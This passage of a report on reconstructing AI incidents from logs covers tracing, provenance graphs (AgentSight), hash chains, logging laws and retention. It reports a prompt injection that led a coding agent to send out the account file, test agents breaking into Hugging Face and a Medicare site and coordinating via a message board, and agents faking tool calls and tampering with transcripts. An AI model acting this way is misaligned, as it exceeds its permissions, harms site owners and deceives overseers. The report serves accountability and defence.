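NTP typically keeps clocks within tens of milliseconds of each other over the internet, and within about a millisecond on a good local network. The Precision Time Protocol (PTP) can keep them within a microsecond. Network cards and switches timestamp PTP messages in hardware, which removes most of the unpredictable delay that software adds, but every device along the route should support the protocol. Power grids and stock exchanges have reasons to pay for this equipment. On a quiet link, NTP can achieve the 12-millisecond accuracy that the warehouse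 would need to match commands by time alone.

An accurate clock is of little use if the log rounds its times. The cart logs to the nearest tenth of a second, and the gateway sends four commands in that time. Clocks also need frequent correction. At the drift rate that Liston's reader gave, a clock gains or loses 10 milliseconds in about 100 seconds, unless the software has learned the clock's rate and compensates for it. Logging each measured offset also helps. Without that record, an investigator who finds a three-second jump in the cart's log can't tell whether the cart paused or its clock changed.

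### Linking the model's request to what the computer did

Trace identifiers work only when software passes them on. An agent's tools may be set up to do this, but an agent with access to a shell (a program that runs typed commands) can start other programs that don't support tracing. The operating system still handles every program launch, opened file and network connection, so it can record them without relying on the agent's software.

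Investigators can turn such a record into a provenance graph. The graph's points are programs, files and connections, and its arrows show how one affected another, such as when a program starts a second program or writes a file. An investigator can follow the arrows backwards from the altered auth.py to the script that wrote it, the shell that ran the script and the agent that opened the shell. Following the arrows forwards from a stolen password file shows where the password may have gone.

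These graphs become hard to use when one program runs for a long time. If the agent read fifty emails and then changed auth.py, the graph shows all fifty as possible influences, because the operating system can't record which of them led to the change. The transcript might narrow the fifty to one, for example if the agent quoted an instruction from that email just before the edit.

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) joins the two kinds of record automatically. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the operating system's core. One of these programs copies the agent's messages to and from the model at the point where they are unencrypted. Another records when the agent, or any program descended from it, starts a process, opens a file or connects to a network.

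AgentSight uses three clues to link a model's response to a later event:

- Descent: the program that acted was started by the agent, or by one of the agent's own programs.
- Timing: the event happened within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after the response.
- Content: a filename, web address or command in the response also appears in the event.

A second language model then reads the combined record and looks for suspicious activity. In one test, a coding agent had to download and build a project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt, read the file that lists the computer's user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which covered the incident from the web page visit through the file transfer. The second model rated the incident a probable attack because the agent's actions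 did not fit its task.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slows Claude Code by running each of three programming tasks three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

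The average slowdown is 2.9%, which most companies could probably accept. But an agent's run time varies, so with three runs some of these differences could be chance. The tests also used one server and one agent at a time, and a machine that runs hundreds of agents might slow down more.

Investigators need accurate links more than fast ones, but there is little evidence of how accurate these links are. Zheng and colleagues say their clues can establish causes definitively, but they report three case studies and no error rate. The clues would fail in some cases. If an agent schedules a script to run at midnight, the operating system's scheduler starts the script, not the agent, and does so hours after the time window has closed. An agent can also assemble a filename from fragments, so that the full name never appears in the model's response.

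AgentSight would miss some information even with better matching. It decrypts the connection to the model but not the reasoning, which the developer encrypts separately, so it too would capture only a summary or an unreadable signature from many commercial models. It records that an agent connected to another company's server, but not what happened there. An agent that gains full administrative rights on the machine, as agents did on an outside sandbox in July 2026, could also turn off the recording. Sending each entry to a different machine as soon as possible would at least preserve the entries made before then.

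### Showing that nobody changed the record

Records that are easy to join are only useful if investigators can rely on them, and each custodian may have a reason to edit its own. A hash chain makes later edits visible. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers the new entry together with the fingerprint before it:

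- fingerprint 1 = hash(entry 1)
- fingerprint 2 = hash(fingerprint 1, entry 2)
- fingerprint 3 = hash(fingerprint 2, entry 3)

Suppose entry 2 is the cart's braking time, and the manufacturer later changes it to make the cart look quicker. Anyone who recalculates the chain will get a different fingerprint 2, and therefore a different fingerprint for every later entry.

The manufacturer could recalculate all the fingerprints as well, and the altered chain would then look perfect. To prevent this, it has to give the latest fingerprint to someone else regularly. If it sends one to the warehouse's owner every hour, the owner can later check that the chain still leads to the same value. The owner learns nothing about the cart's movements from the fingerprint itself. The interval should be short, because a collision at 10:01 would otherwise leave the manufacturer almost an hour to rewrite the entry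 before sending the next fingerprint.

A fingerprint held outside Tesla might have helped in the Key Largo case. If the car had sent a fingerprint of the snapshot to an independent body when it sent the snapshot to Tesla, the plaintiffs would not have needed years to establish that the snapshot existed, and they could have checked any copy Tesla produced against the fingerprint. They would still have needed the copy, because a fingerprint can't restore a deleted file.

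A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when the machine wrote it. The cart logged its braking at 10:00:03.5 with a clock that was 3 seconds slow, and a chain would preserve that wrong time. If an agent puts a false statement in its transcript before the software calculates the fingerprint, the chain preserves it too. The chain doesn't reveal an event that nobody logged either, because the next entry follows the last one as usual. To find such errors, an investigator has to compare the record with another that the same party does not control.

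### Where the links break

The warehouse example worked because three companies agreed to pass on the same identifier and log it every time. An agent that calls outside services can't rely on such an agreement. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, explains that a trace breaks when a service drops the header. It argues that a standard header will survive because other software recognises it. But W3C allows a service to start a new trace on purpose, so that outsiders can't use the identifier to connect a customer's requests. W3C asks companies to do this as little as possible, for instance only on login requests that go to or come from outside.

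A service that starts a new trace can keep the connection by logging the old identifier next to the new one. It can also return its new identifier to the caller. W3C has been developing a way to carry trace information in responses, but it was still a candidate standard in August 2025, according to W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025).

Sampling removes more of the record, especially when each system chooses independently which requests to log. The first system can use the flags field in the traceparent header to mark the requests it logs. If it marks one request in ten and the other systems follow its choice, those requests appear in every log, but the rest are still missing. Each system may also ignore the flag, which W3C treats as a recommendation because a caller may be faulty or malicious and a busy service may be unable to keep up.

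Some tools wait until each request finishes, then keep only the traces of slow or failed ones. This works well for finding faults in a website, but an agent may leak a file quickly and without an error, and the tool would then discard its trace along with thousands of similar ones.

When one entry is missing from a trace, the remaining entries may show where the gap is. If the gateway's supplier has discarded b2, the cart's log still lists b2 as the parent of the braking, so the investigator knows that an entry is missing and whom to ask. If the cart's entry is missing instead, nothing in the other two logs proves that it existed.

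Records of an attack are harder to join because attackers have no reason to send a trace identifier. The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote their own code and ran it partly from someone else's sandbox. Even if they had sent an identifier, Hugging Face would have been unwise to trust it, since W3C warns that a malicious caller can forge identifiers that collide with real ones and make the data unusable. An identifier is more reliable if the operator's network adds it at a point the agent does not control. For example, OpenAI could have labelled each connection to its package server with the test run that made it. Investigators could then have matched entries in the server's log to particular transcripts, even though many agents shared a credential. The label would not have covered connections the agents made from a machine outside OpenAI's network.

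Even inside that network, a trace would not have shown the agents cooperating. When one agent left a message on the package server and another acted on it an hour later, the second agent's actions belonged to a different trace. Tracing tools can link two traces only if whatever stores the message keeps the sender's identifier with it. Nobody had designed the package server to carry messages.

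## What do laws and standards require to be logged?

The warehouse investigator could have found the right stop command at once if the three companies had agreed to log a common identifier. Companies have little reason to agree to this on their own, so a law or a standard might have to require it. Most existing rules only require an organisation to keep records of its own system. They differ on which events it must record and how long it must keep the records, and few of them deal with linking those records to anyone else's.

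### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.

The article defines these events mostly by their purpose. The logs must help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, track its performance after it goes on sale, and monitor it in use. The article gives a concrete list only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

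Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out for themselves which events are relevant. Article 12 does not mention prompts, tool calls or a model's reasoning, and it does not require an identifier that other organisations could use. It also does not require timestamps, apart from the biometric start and end times.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper on how people work with AI systems, argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to comply with the article. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight. For example, a log might show that a recruiter accepted an agent's shortlist, but not that she thought a colleague had already checked it. The paper's interpretation of the law does not bind courts.

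The logging duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, postponed it. According to *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an annotated copy of the law, the duty will now start on December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I.

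### A six-month minimum

Article 19 requires a system's provider to keep these logs, and Article 26 gives the deployer the same duty. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, a broader meaning than Chan and colleagues give the word. Each must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise.

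The Act therefore sets a common minimum retention period of six months. If all three warehouse companies had kept to it, an investigator who started on day 40 could have read every log, not only the transcripts. Six months still leaves little margin, because collecting the data on the Iberian blackout took five.

The minimum has gaps because each party has to keep only the logs under its control. Suppose the warehouse's agent and carts both count as high-risk, which is far from certain. The warehouse's owner is a deployer but holds none of the three logs. The gateway only splits instructions into commands, so it may not count as an AI system, and its supplier could still delete commands after 30 days. On day 40, the investigator would have records of the agent's order and the cart's braking, but not of the gateway's commands between them.

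The model's reasoning could be missing too. A company that builds a hiring system on a commercial model becomes the provider of that system, and Article 19 requires that company, not the model's developer, to keep the logs. The company may have the reasoning only in encrypted form, and keeping it for six months does little good unless the developer decrypts it.

Article 25 partly addresses this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Many free and open-source components are exempt. The agreement could require a supplier to log a trace identifier, or to decrypt reasoning after an accident, but the Act mentions neither, so the provider would have to request these terms on its own initiative.

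### What happens to evidence after a serious incident

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report and complete it later.

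The fixed deadlines matter when records are fragmented because a provider with only its own log might need months to establish a causal link, and without a deadline it could wait until then to report. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, so at least two custodians know that their logs may be needed.

Article 73 also protects some of the evidence. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not investigate in any way that alters the system and might affect a later evaluation of the causes. It could not, for instance, retrain the model to see whether the fault disappears. This helps keep the original version available for a rerun. But the rule covers changes to the system and doesn't expressly suspend the deletion of logs. It also binds only the provider, and only until the provider informs the authorities.

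An authority can demand a provider's logs under Article 21, but again only those the provider controls. It could then compare logs from several companies, but it would have to match the entries itself. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little effect until the postponed rules on those systems apply.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, including tracking, documenting and reporting serious incidents. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties.

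An earlier draft required developers to report the "chain of events" behind an incident and analyse its root causes. Ezell and colleagues objected that the EU had not described how to do this analysis or what information to base it on. The final code is more specific and requires the report to describe, as far as possible, the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind those outputs, and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. A developer can hardly do this without a transcript, although the code doesn't prescribe a format for one.

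The developer must keep the documentation it gathers on an incident for at least five years, ten times the minimum for logs of high-risk systems. This requirement doesn't cover records the developer never collected, such as a cloud provider's traffic log that expired before anyone asked for it.

The code sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved. In the attack on Hugging Face, that would have been about July 20, a week after the attack ended. The deadlines therefore don't limit how long two companies take to discover that they are investigating the same event.

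### Two logging standards, both still drafts

The AI Act leaves the technical details of logging to voluntary standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will review each finished European standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, have a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the law.

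Two draft standards cover logging. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, sets general requirements for AI system logs. The European one, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to Article 12. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for enquiry, when national members comment on it. A Luxembourg government data sheet from July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), lists both as under development.

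The same sheet lists EN 18286, a standard on quality management for AI companies, as published. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to July 12, 2026 and its entry into force to October 14. So a company can already buy a European standard for organising its compliance work, but not the one on what its systems should log.

The standards bodies are short of time. The catalogue lists May 30, 2027 as the publication date for the European logging standard, six months before the logging duty starts for hiring systems and similar uses, and the Commission has to review the standard in between. To save time, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed AI standards to skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well. They would then address comments from the enquiry only in the next edition, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers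 had already pointed out.

#### What the international draft requires

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European version of the ISO/IEC 24970 draft that went to a vote in November 2025, uses all three.

| Topic | Wording in the 2025 draft | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Links | Logging must make it possible to trace between several events and log entries, if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible | Shall |
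| Timestamps | Entries about events carry a timestamp | Should |
| Accuracy | The timestamp is as accurate and precise as the type of event requires | Shall |
| Order | Entries appear in the order of the events, where feasible | Should |
| Sensor data | Logs contain camera images, location data and similar inputs | Can |
| Source | An entry names the component, system or user that generated it | Can |

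The clause on links comes closest to requiring a join key. If risk management calls for it, the warehouse's agent would have to log its stop order so that an investigator can trace it to the tool call. It is less clear whether the link has to extend to the cart. The agent's operator could argue that the cart belongs to a different system, or that another company's radio protocol makes the link infeasible. The clause doesn't prescribe a format for the identifier, so two companies could comply and still have logs that don't match.

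The accuracy clause has a similar weakness, because a manufacturer can judge its clock by its own needs. A cart manufacturer that uses the log to schedule maintenance might reasonably decide that its clock needs to be right to within a few seconds. That would be accurate enough for tracking brake wear, but not for finding one command among 240.

The draft's documentation rules may be more useful to investigators. The technical documentation must describe the accuracy and precision of the timestamps, the structure of the log data, the interfaces with other systems, and how the system handles failures, such as a log running out of memory. An investigator who read this before merging any files would know that the cart rounds its times to a tenth of a second, and might learn that "stop" means something different in each log.

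The draft also has a clause on third-party access to logs, according to the contents list of the German edition (DIN, *Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025). The final text may differ.

#### What the European draft adds

The European draft *AI trustworthiness framework*, from CEN and CENELEC, comes close to making reconstruction the purpose of logging. It takes traceability under Article 12 to mean being able to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

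This aim is narrower than establishing how an accident happened. In the warehouse, three separate reconstructions could each show a system working as intended and still not explain the collision.

The draft's definition of an event would help because it includes expected changes that do not happen. A cart's failure to acknowledge a command could therefore be an event worth logging.

The other provision requires the provider of a system that could cause irreversible harm to keep its logs until the harm can be identified and attributed. That could take much longer than six months. For example, if a faulty medical system gives patients too much radiation, the harm may take years to appear. But each provider assesses the hazards of its own system. The agent's operator might foresee that a worker could be crushed and keep its transcripts for years, while the gateway's supplier treats the gateway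 as just a radio product and keeps only the legal minimum.

### Storage periods for US federal agencies

The United States has no general federal law on AI logs, but it has detailed rules for the government's own computers. In August 2021 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-21-31, which specified what federal agencies had to log. It followed the SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers got into several agencies through a software update. Agencies had to keep most logs for 12 months in active storage, where analysts can search them quickly, and for another 18 months in cheaper cold storage. They had to keep complete copies of network traffic, which take up far more space, for a minimum of only 72 hours.

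The memorandum goes further than the AI Act on linking log entries. Its list of basic data for each entry includes an accurate timestamp, a device identifier, a session or transaction identifier and the addresses at both ends of a connection. Where possible, each event should also have its own identifier to help analysts correlate logs. Agencies must give relevant logs to the government's cybersecurity agency and the FBI on request.

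This works because one government can give the same instructions to all its agencies. The memorandum doesn't bind the private companies that exchange data with agency systems, except through contracts. It predates today's AI agents, and its list of log types doesn't include prompts or reasoning. An agency that followed it fully could have 30 months of records showing which server its AI agent contacted but not why.

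Agencies also found the memorandum hard to carry out. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had missed the deadline for advanced logging.

NIST's 2006 log management guide, which is not legally binding, gives much shorter retention periods as examples: one to two weeks for low-impact systems, one to three months for moderate-impact ones and three to 12 months for high-impact ones. Two organisations that each hold part of the logs of an incident could both follow these examples and still delete their parts months apart. The guide also advises organisations to synchronise their clocks where possible.

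### State laws on frontier AI

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, which are the most capable and expensive AI models. Both laws focus on incident reporting and contain little about logs.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law doesn't require a log, a sequence of events or an analysis of causes.

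The law's main record-keeping rule covers documents. Large developers must publish their safety framework, and they may redact trade secrets or security details if they keep the unredacted text for five years. A regulator could therefore still check what a company had promised to do about risks, even long after the company had deleted the logs of what its model did.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, certain events that cause death or injury, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so it would have to qualify under the part about deception, which excludes deception during tests designed to provoke it. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill, so the exclusion might not apply, but a developer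 could argue either way.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report. Earlier reports give other companies more time to search their logs before the logs expire. If Hugging Face keeps a log for 30 days, for example, a report on day three leaves it almost four weeks to search, while a report on day 15 leaves it about two weeks.

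### Clocks, identifiers and incidents that fall outside the rules

The clearest rule on clocks comes from ISO/IEC 27002, a published standard for information security in general. According to a paraphrase by ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, an organisation should link all its logs to the same synchronised time source, and should correct for and record any time differences in logs from third-party applications. The warehouse investigator had no such record of the time difference. A company can adopt this practice now, without waiting for either AI standard, but ISO/IEC 27002 is voluntary, and two companies may still use different time sources.

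Swiss data-protection rules quoted by EDÖB, the country's data protection authority, require certain logs to be kept for at least a year and stored separately from the system that processes the personal data. This separation makes it harder for an intruder who takes over that system to erase the evidence. Investigators can still reconstruct an incident as long as the log entries contain an identifier that is preserved when they are moved to separate storage.

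The clearest gap is in who has to log. The AI Act exempts most testing and development before a system goes on the market, so Article 12 probably would not have covered the OpenAI test runs that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It would not have covered Hugging Face's server logs either, because a victim's server is not a high-risk AI system. Crash recorders in road vehicles have their own rules, which set a recording period in seconds and do not cover the records of a company whose software sends the car instructions.

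A common format for incident reports could help authorities reconstruct such cases. The Luxembourg sheet lists another draft, ISO/IEC 25870, on the data elements of AI incident reports. If it includes a field for identifiers found in the logs, an authority with reports from two companies could notice that both mention the same server or account. OpenAI and Hugging Face made that connection only after one had warned the other.

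The table compares what the rules require of each custodian. Retention is the only column where a law sets the same minimum for different private custodians.

| Instrument | Status in October 2026 | Events | Who keeps the record | How long | Links and clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Law; logging duty applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Those relevant to risk, substantial changes and monitoring | Provider and deployer, for logs they control | At least six months | No common identifier or clock |
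| EU code of practice | Published; voluntary | Serious incidents, including the inputs and outputs involved | Developer that signs | Five years for incident documentation | Chain of events, but no common identifier |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Chosen according to risk | Organisation responsible for the system | Set by its own documented policy | Conditional duty to link entries; timestamps as accurate as the event requires |
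| prEN 18229-1 | Draft | Those relevant to Article 12, including expected changes that fail to happen | Mainly the provider | For irreversible harm, until it can be identified and attributed | Builds on ISO/IEC 24970 |
| ISO/IEC 27002 | Published; voluntary | Security events such as file access and configuration changes | Organisation that follows it | Set by the organisation | One synchronised time source within the organisation |
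| M-21-31 | US government policy, issued in 2021 | Network, identity, cloud and system events | Federal agency | 12 months active and 18 months cold for most logs | Session identifier and accurate timestamp; event identifier where possible |
| NIST guide | Published advice | Security events | Organisation that follows it | Examples from one week to 12 months | Synchronised clocks where possible |
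| California's frontier law | In force | Critical safety incidents | Developer | Five years for uncensored safety documents | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Safety incidents, within 72 hours | Developer | No general period for logs | None |

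## Who should keep the records, and for how long?

Records need to be kept long enough that they still exist when someone discovers the incident. On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had documented the intrusion by August 12, 54 days later, and told Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on September 10, 83 days after the break-in. The government's own systems had not detected it. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that without the company's email the breach "might not have been discovered", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

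Many accounts date the intrusion to June 18. The agent got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19 in eastern Australia, when it was still the evening of June 18 in UTC, so both dates are right. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), an article on a news blog, counts 84 days to the notification, apparently because it combines the UTC date of the break-in with the Australian date of the email. An analyst who searched a server's local-time logs for June 18 would have looked at the wrong day.

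### What each side could establish

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) has the most detailed timeline. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, took it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

OpenAI knew what the agent had been trying to do. It had asked the agent, which was internal and lacked a public model's usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare site. There, without an account or password, it found a way to make the server run commands sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back.

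OpenAI's email described these actions and offered "supporting evidence". Bot Mutiny adds that the email named an affected page and a data file. An analyst could use those two names as join keys when searching the server's logs.

Services Australia could quickly check part of this account. Its security team read the email on September 11, started work on it in earnest after the weekend, on September 14, and confirmed the next day that the weakness was real. But this only showed that someone could break in this way in September. To confirm that the agent had done so in June, the agency needed either its server logs from that month or the test file. A file usually keeps its creation time until someone deletes the file, so this evidence can outlast a log with a short retention period.

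Repairs can destroy such traces. The agency's staff were securing the system while they investigated, and the responsible minister later asked for the site's data to be moved to a newer platform, as Information Age reported. Both steps make sense, but someone should copy the old server first.

The agency's logs were also needed to check OpenAI's account of what had not happened. In the email, OpenAI said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts the claim about credentials in its headline, unless iTnews and OpenAI mean different things by the word. A transcript shows only what the server returned to the agent, whereas a sufficiently detailed server log could show every file that the agent's instructions opened.

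The government's account of the wider incident also changed. In September the deputy prime minister said the agent's dealings with three other government sites appeared to be "entirely normal" and to involve only public information. But at one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agent had tried to get non-public data. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five Australian government sites. If the owner of one of those sites had let its logs expire after the first reassurance, it could not have checked the later account.

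### The shortest-lived record sets the limit

A full reconstruction is possible only until a custodian deletes the first record that investigators can't do without. Suppose they need three records, which their custodians keep for 7, 30 and 90 days. If someone discovers the incident on day 20, one of the three has already gone. In general, if the retention periods are r₁, r₂ and so on, and every custodian has stopped deleting by day t, investigators can have the full set only if

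t < min(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ).

In the example, the limit is seven days. Extending the 90-day period to a year would not change that limit, but extending the seven-day period to 30 days would more than quadruple the time available. Money for longer retention is therefore best spent on the custodian with the shortest period, which may be a small supplier that nobody thinks of as part of an AI system.

After an incident is discovered, somebody has to tell the other custodians before they will stop deleting their logs. The table shows how this would have affected three hypothetical logs, kept for 30, 60 and 90 days, in the Medicare intrusion.

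| Date in Australia | Days since the intrusion | Event | Logs of June 19 that would still exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 12 | 54 | OpenAI has documented the intrusion | 60-day and 90-day |
| September 10 | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 90-day |
| September 11 | 84 | The agency reads the email | 90-day |
| September 22 | 95 | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | None |

If the agency kept its server logs for 60 days, it lost the evidence during the 29 days between OpenAI's internal note and its email. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it now thinks it better to inform people "even with partial information". Log deletion is a reason to favor the new policy, since the victim's logs may expire while the developer is still establishing what happened.

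Logs also need to be kept long enough to cover the earliest event investigators must explain, which may come well before the harm. The agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board around May 26, while the main model was still in training. When OpenAI's inquiry began on July 19, records of that observation were about 54 days old. A log kept for 30 days would have covered the whole attack but none of the period in which the agents may have learned to cooperate.

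The records an investigator needs depend on the question. OpenAI could describe the Medicare break-in without the agency's logs because its own transcript included the responses the server sent to the agent. If that transcript had expired, the agency's logs might have shown that someone ran commands on the server, but not that it was an AI agent researching medical spending.

### How long developers keep their records

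Developers treat their customers' records differently from those of their own tests. In 2025, Anthropic kept records of customers' use of its AI systems for 30 days by default, which Ezell and colleagues took as a model. OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers under a zero-retention agreement, except that it may keep suspected child abuse images, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*.

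OpenAI has kept at least some records of its own tests for much longer. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), Kwon said on October 6 that the company was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, so some of those records were at least ten months old. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 specialised AI chips. OpenAI is searching for signs of unauthorised access to websites, password actions and sensitive credentials, among other things, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. By early October the company had notified more than 100 organisations.

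The Medicare case came to light because of this longer retention. OpenAI began reviewing old runs only after the attack on Hugging Face. If it had kept test transcripts for only 30 days, the Medicare transcript would have been deleted on July 18 (UTC), the day before the alert that started the company's Hugging Face inquiry. Neither OpenAI nor the agency would then have had much reason to suspect a break-in.

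A customer's agent could break into a website in the same way, and the developer might have no records left to search by the time anyone suspected it. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed "hundreds of millions of transcripts" and found no similar case, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That review could only cover transcripts that still existed, which limits what its clean result shows. If some of them came from customers under a 30-day default, a run from June would probably have been missing by August unless something had caused Anthropic to keep it.

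### Four ways to keep the records

Joint retention means keeping related records for a common period with the links between them intact, in one store or several. Companies can instead delete records early and rely on someone to stop the deletion in time. Suppose the warehouse cart's manufacturer keeps the cart's log for 7 days, the gateway's supplier keeps commands for 30 days, and the agent's operator keeps transcripts for 90 days.

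In the simplest arrangement, all three companies send copies to one central store, which keeps everything for 90 days. An investigator who starts on day 20 finds all three records in one place. The danger is that one party controls the records, as Tesla controlled the Key Largo crash data. A central store therefore needs an operator with no stake in the outcome, or at least a second copy elsewhere.

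The record store also has to be out of the agents' reach. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their Hugging Face dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained fake tool calls, which showed one command while the machine ran another. The fakes the researchers noticed were small tests, but better ones would have been harder to notice. Some agents also realised that they could edit or delete the log files inside their own containers, but correctly concluded that these were not the real record. The store should therefore let the agent's environment add new entries but not change old ones.

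The companies could instead keep separate stores and share an index that lists each record's trace identifier, time, custodian and deletion date. Each company could then release only the entries that an investigator needs. The index would not make records last longer, so the companies would also have to agree on a common retention period. Without one, an investigator who checked the index on day 20 would find that the cart's log had expired two weeks earlier.

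OpenAI is previewing a system, Private Safety Processing, that separates the records in a similar way. The customer receives the full safety alerts and keeps the content in encrypted storage that it controls. OpenAI sees only an alert's category and severity unless the customer shares more. An investigator would have to get the content from the customer, who may be responsible for the misuse.

A company can also deposit copies with an independent custodian, which opens them only under agreed conditions. This protects the evidence from a company that might want to destroy it, and the company can encrypt the deposit so that the custodian can't read it alone. The companies don't have to deposit everything. If the cart's manufacturer deposits its seven-day log for 90 days, the time limit for a full reconstruction rises from seven days to 30. If the gateway's supplier does the same, the limit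 rises to 90 days, and the agent's operator never has to hand over its transcripts. But a custodian can't correct a false record, so the deposit should include a log from a machine that the agent doesn't control.

The last arrangement is to delete records after a short default period unless someone issues a preservation hold, which suspends routine deletion of the relevant records. This stores the least data. It works well when people notice an accident immediately, as when cart 7 hits a shelf in front of the morning shift, but if nobody notices for weeks, the records may already have been deleted.

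| Arrangement | What survives if discovery comes on day 20 | Who controls access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central store, 90 days | All three records | Operator of the store | One party can withhold, lose or alter everything |
| Separate stores, shared index | Gateway and agent records; the cart's too if the companies agree on a common period | Each company | Investigators need every company's cooperation |
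| Independent custodian | Everything deposited for long enough | Custodian, under agreed rules | Someone has to pay for it, and give it the authority to open deposits |
| Short defaults with a hold | Gateway and agent records, if the hold comes in time | Each company | Depends on early discovery |

The choice between them should depend on how long an incident is likely to go unnoticed. For a machine whose incidents are collisions, placing a hold on the logs within hours may be enough, provided the recorder doesn't overwrite them first. For an agent with internet access, 54 days is a realistic delay, and OpenAI's review may yet find older cases. Separate stores with an index and a common retention period of at least six months, which is also the EU's minimum for high-risk systems, would have covered the Medicare case with about three months to spare. Depositing the shortest-lived or most contested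 logs elsewhere would address the worst of the trust problem without creating one enormous store. This judgement rests on very few incidents, and a longer delay in the next one would change the retention period needed.

### Who can stop the deletion?

Within a company, the legal or security team can usually order a hold, but getting another company to preserve its records is harder. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, but only its own, unless a court orders others to preserve theirs. Federal law also lets a government agency require a provider of communications or remote computing services to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while the agency seeks a court order. That law may not cover an AI company's records of its own internal tests, because it was written for services that handle other people's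 data.

All these powers depend on knowing whom to ask. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible. Until then, nobody had a reason to send OpenAI a hold. Default retention therefore has to last at least until the company responsible is identified.

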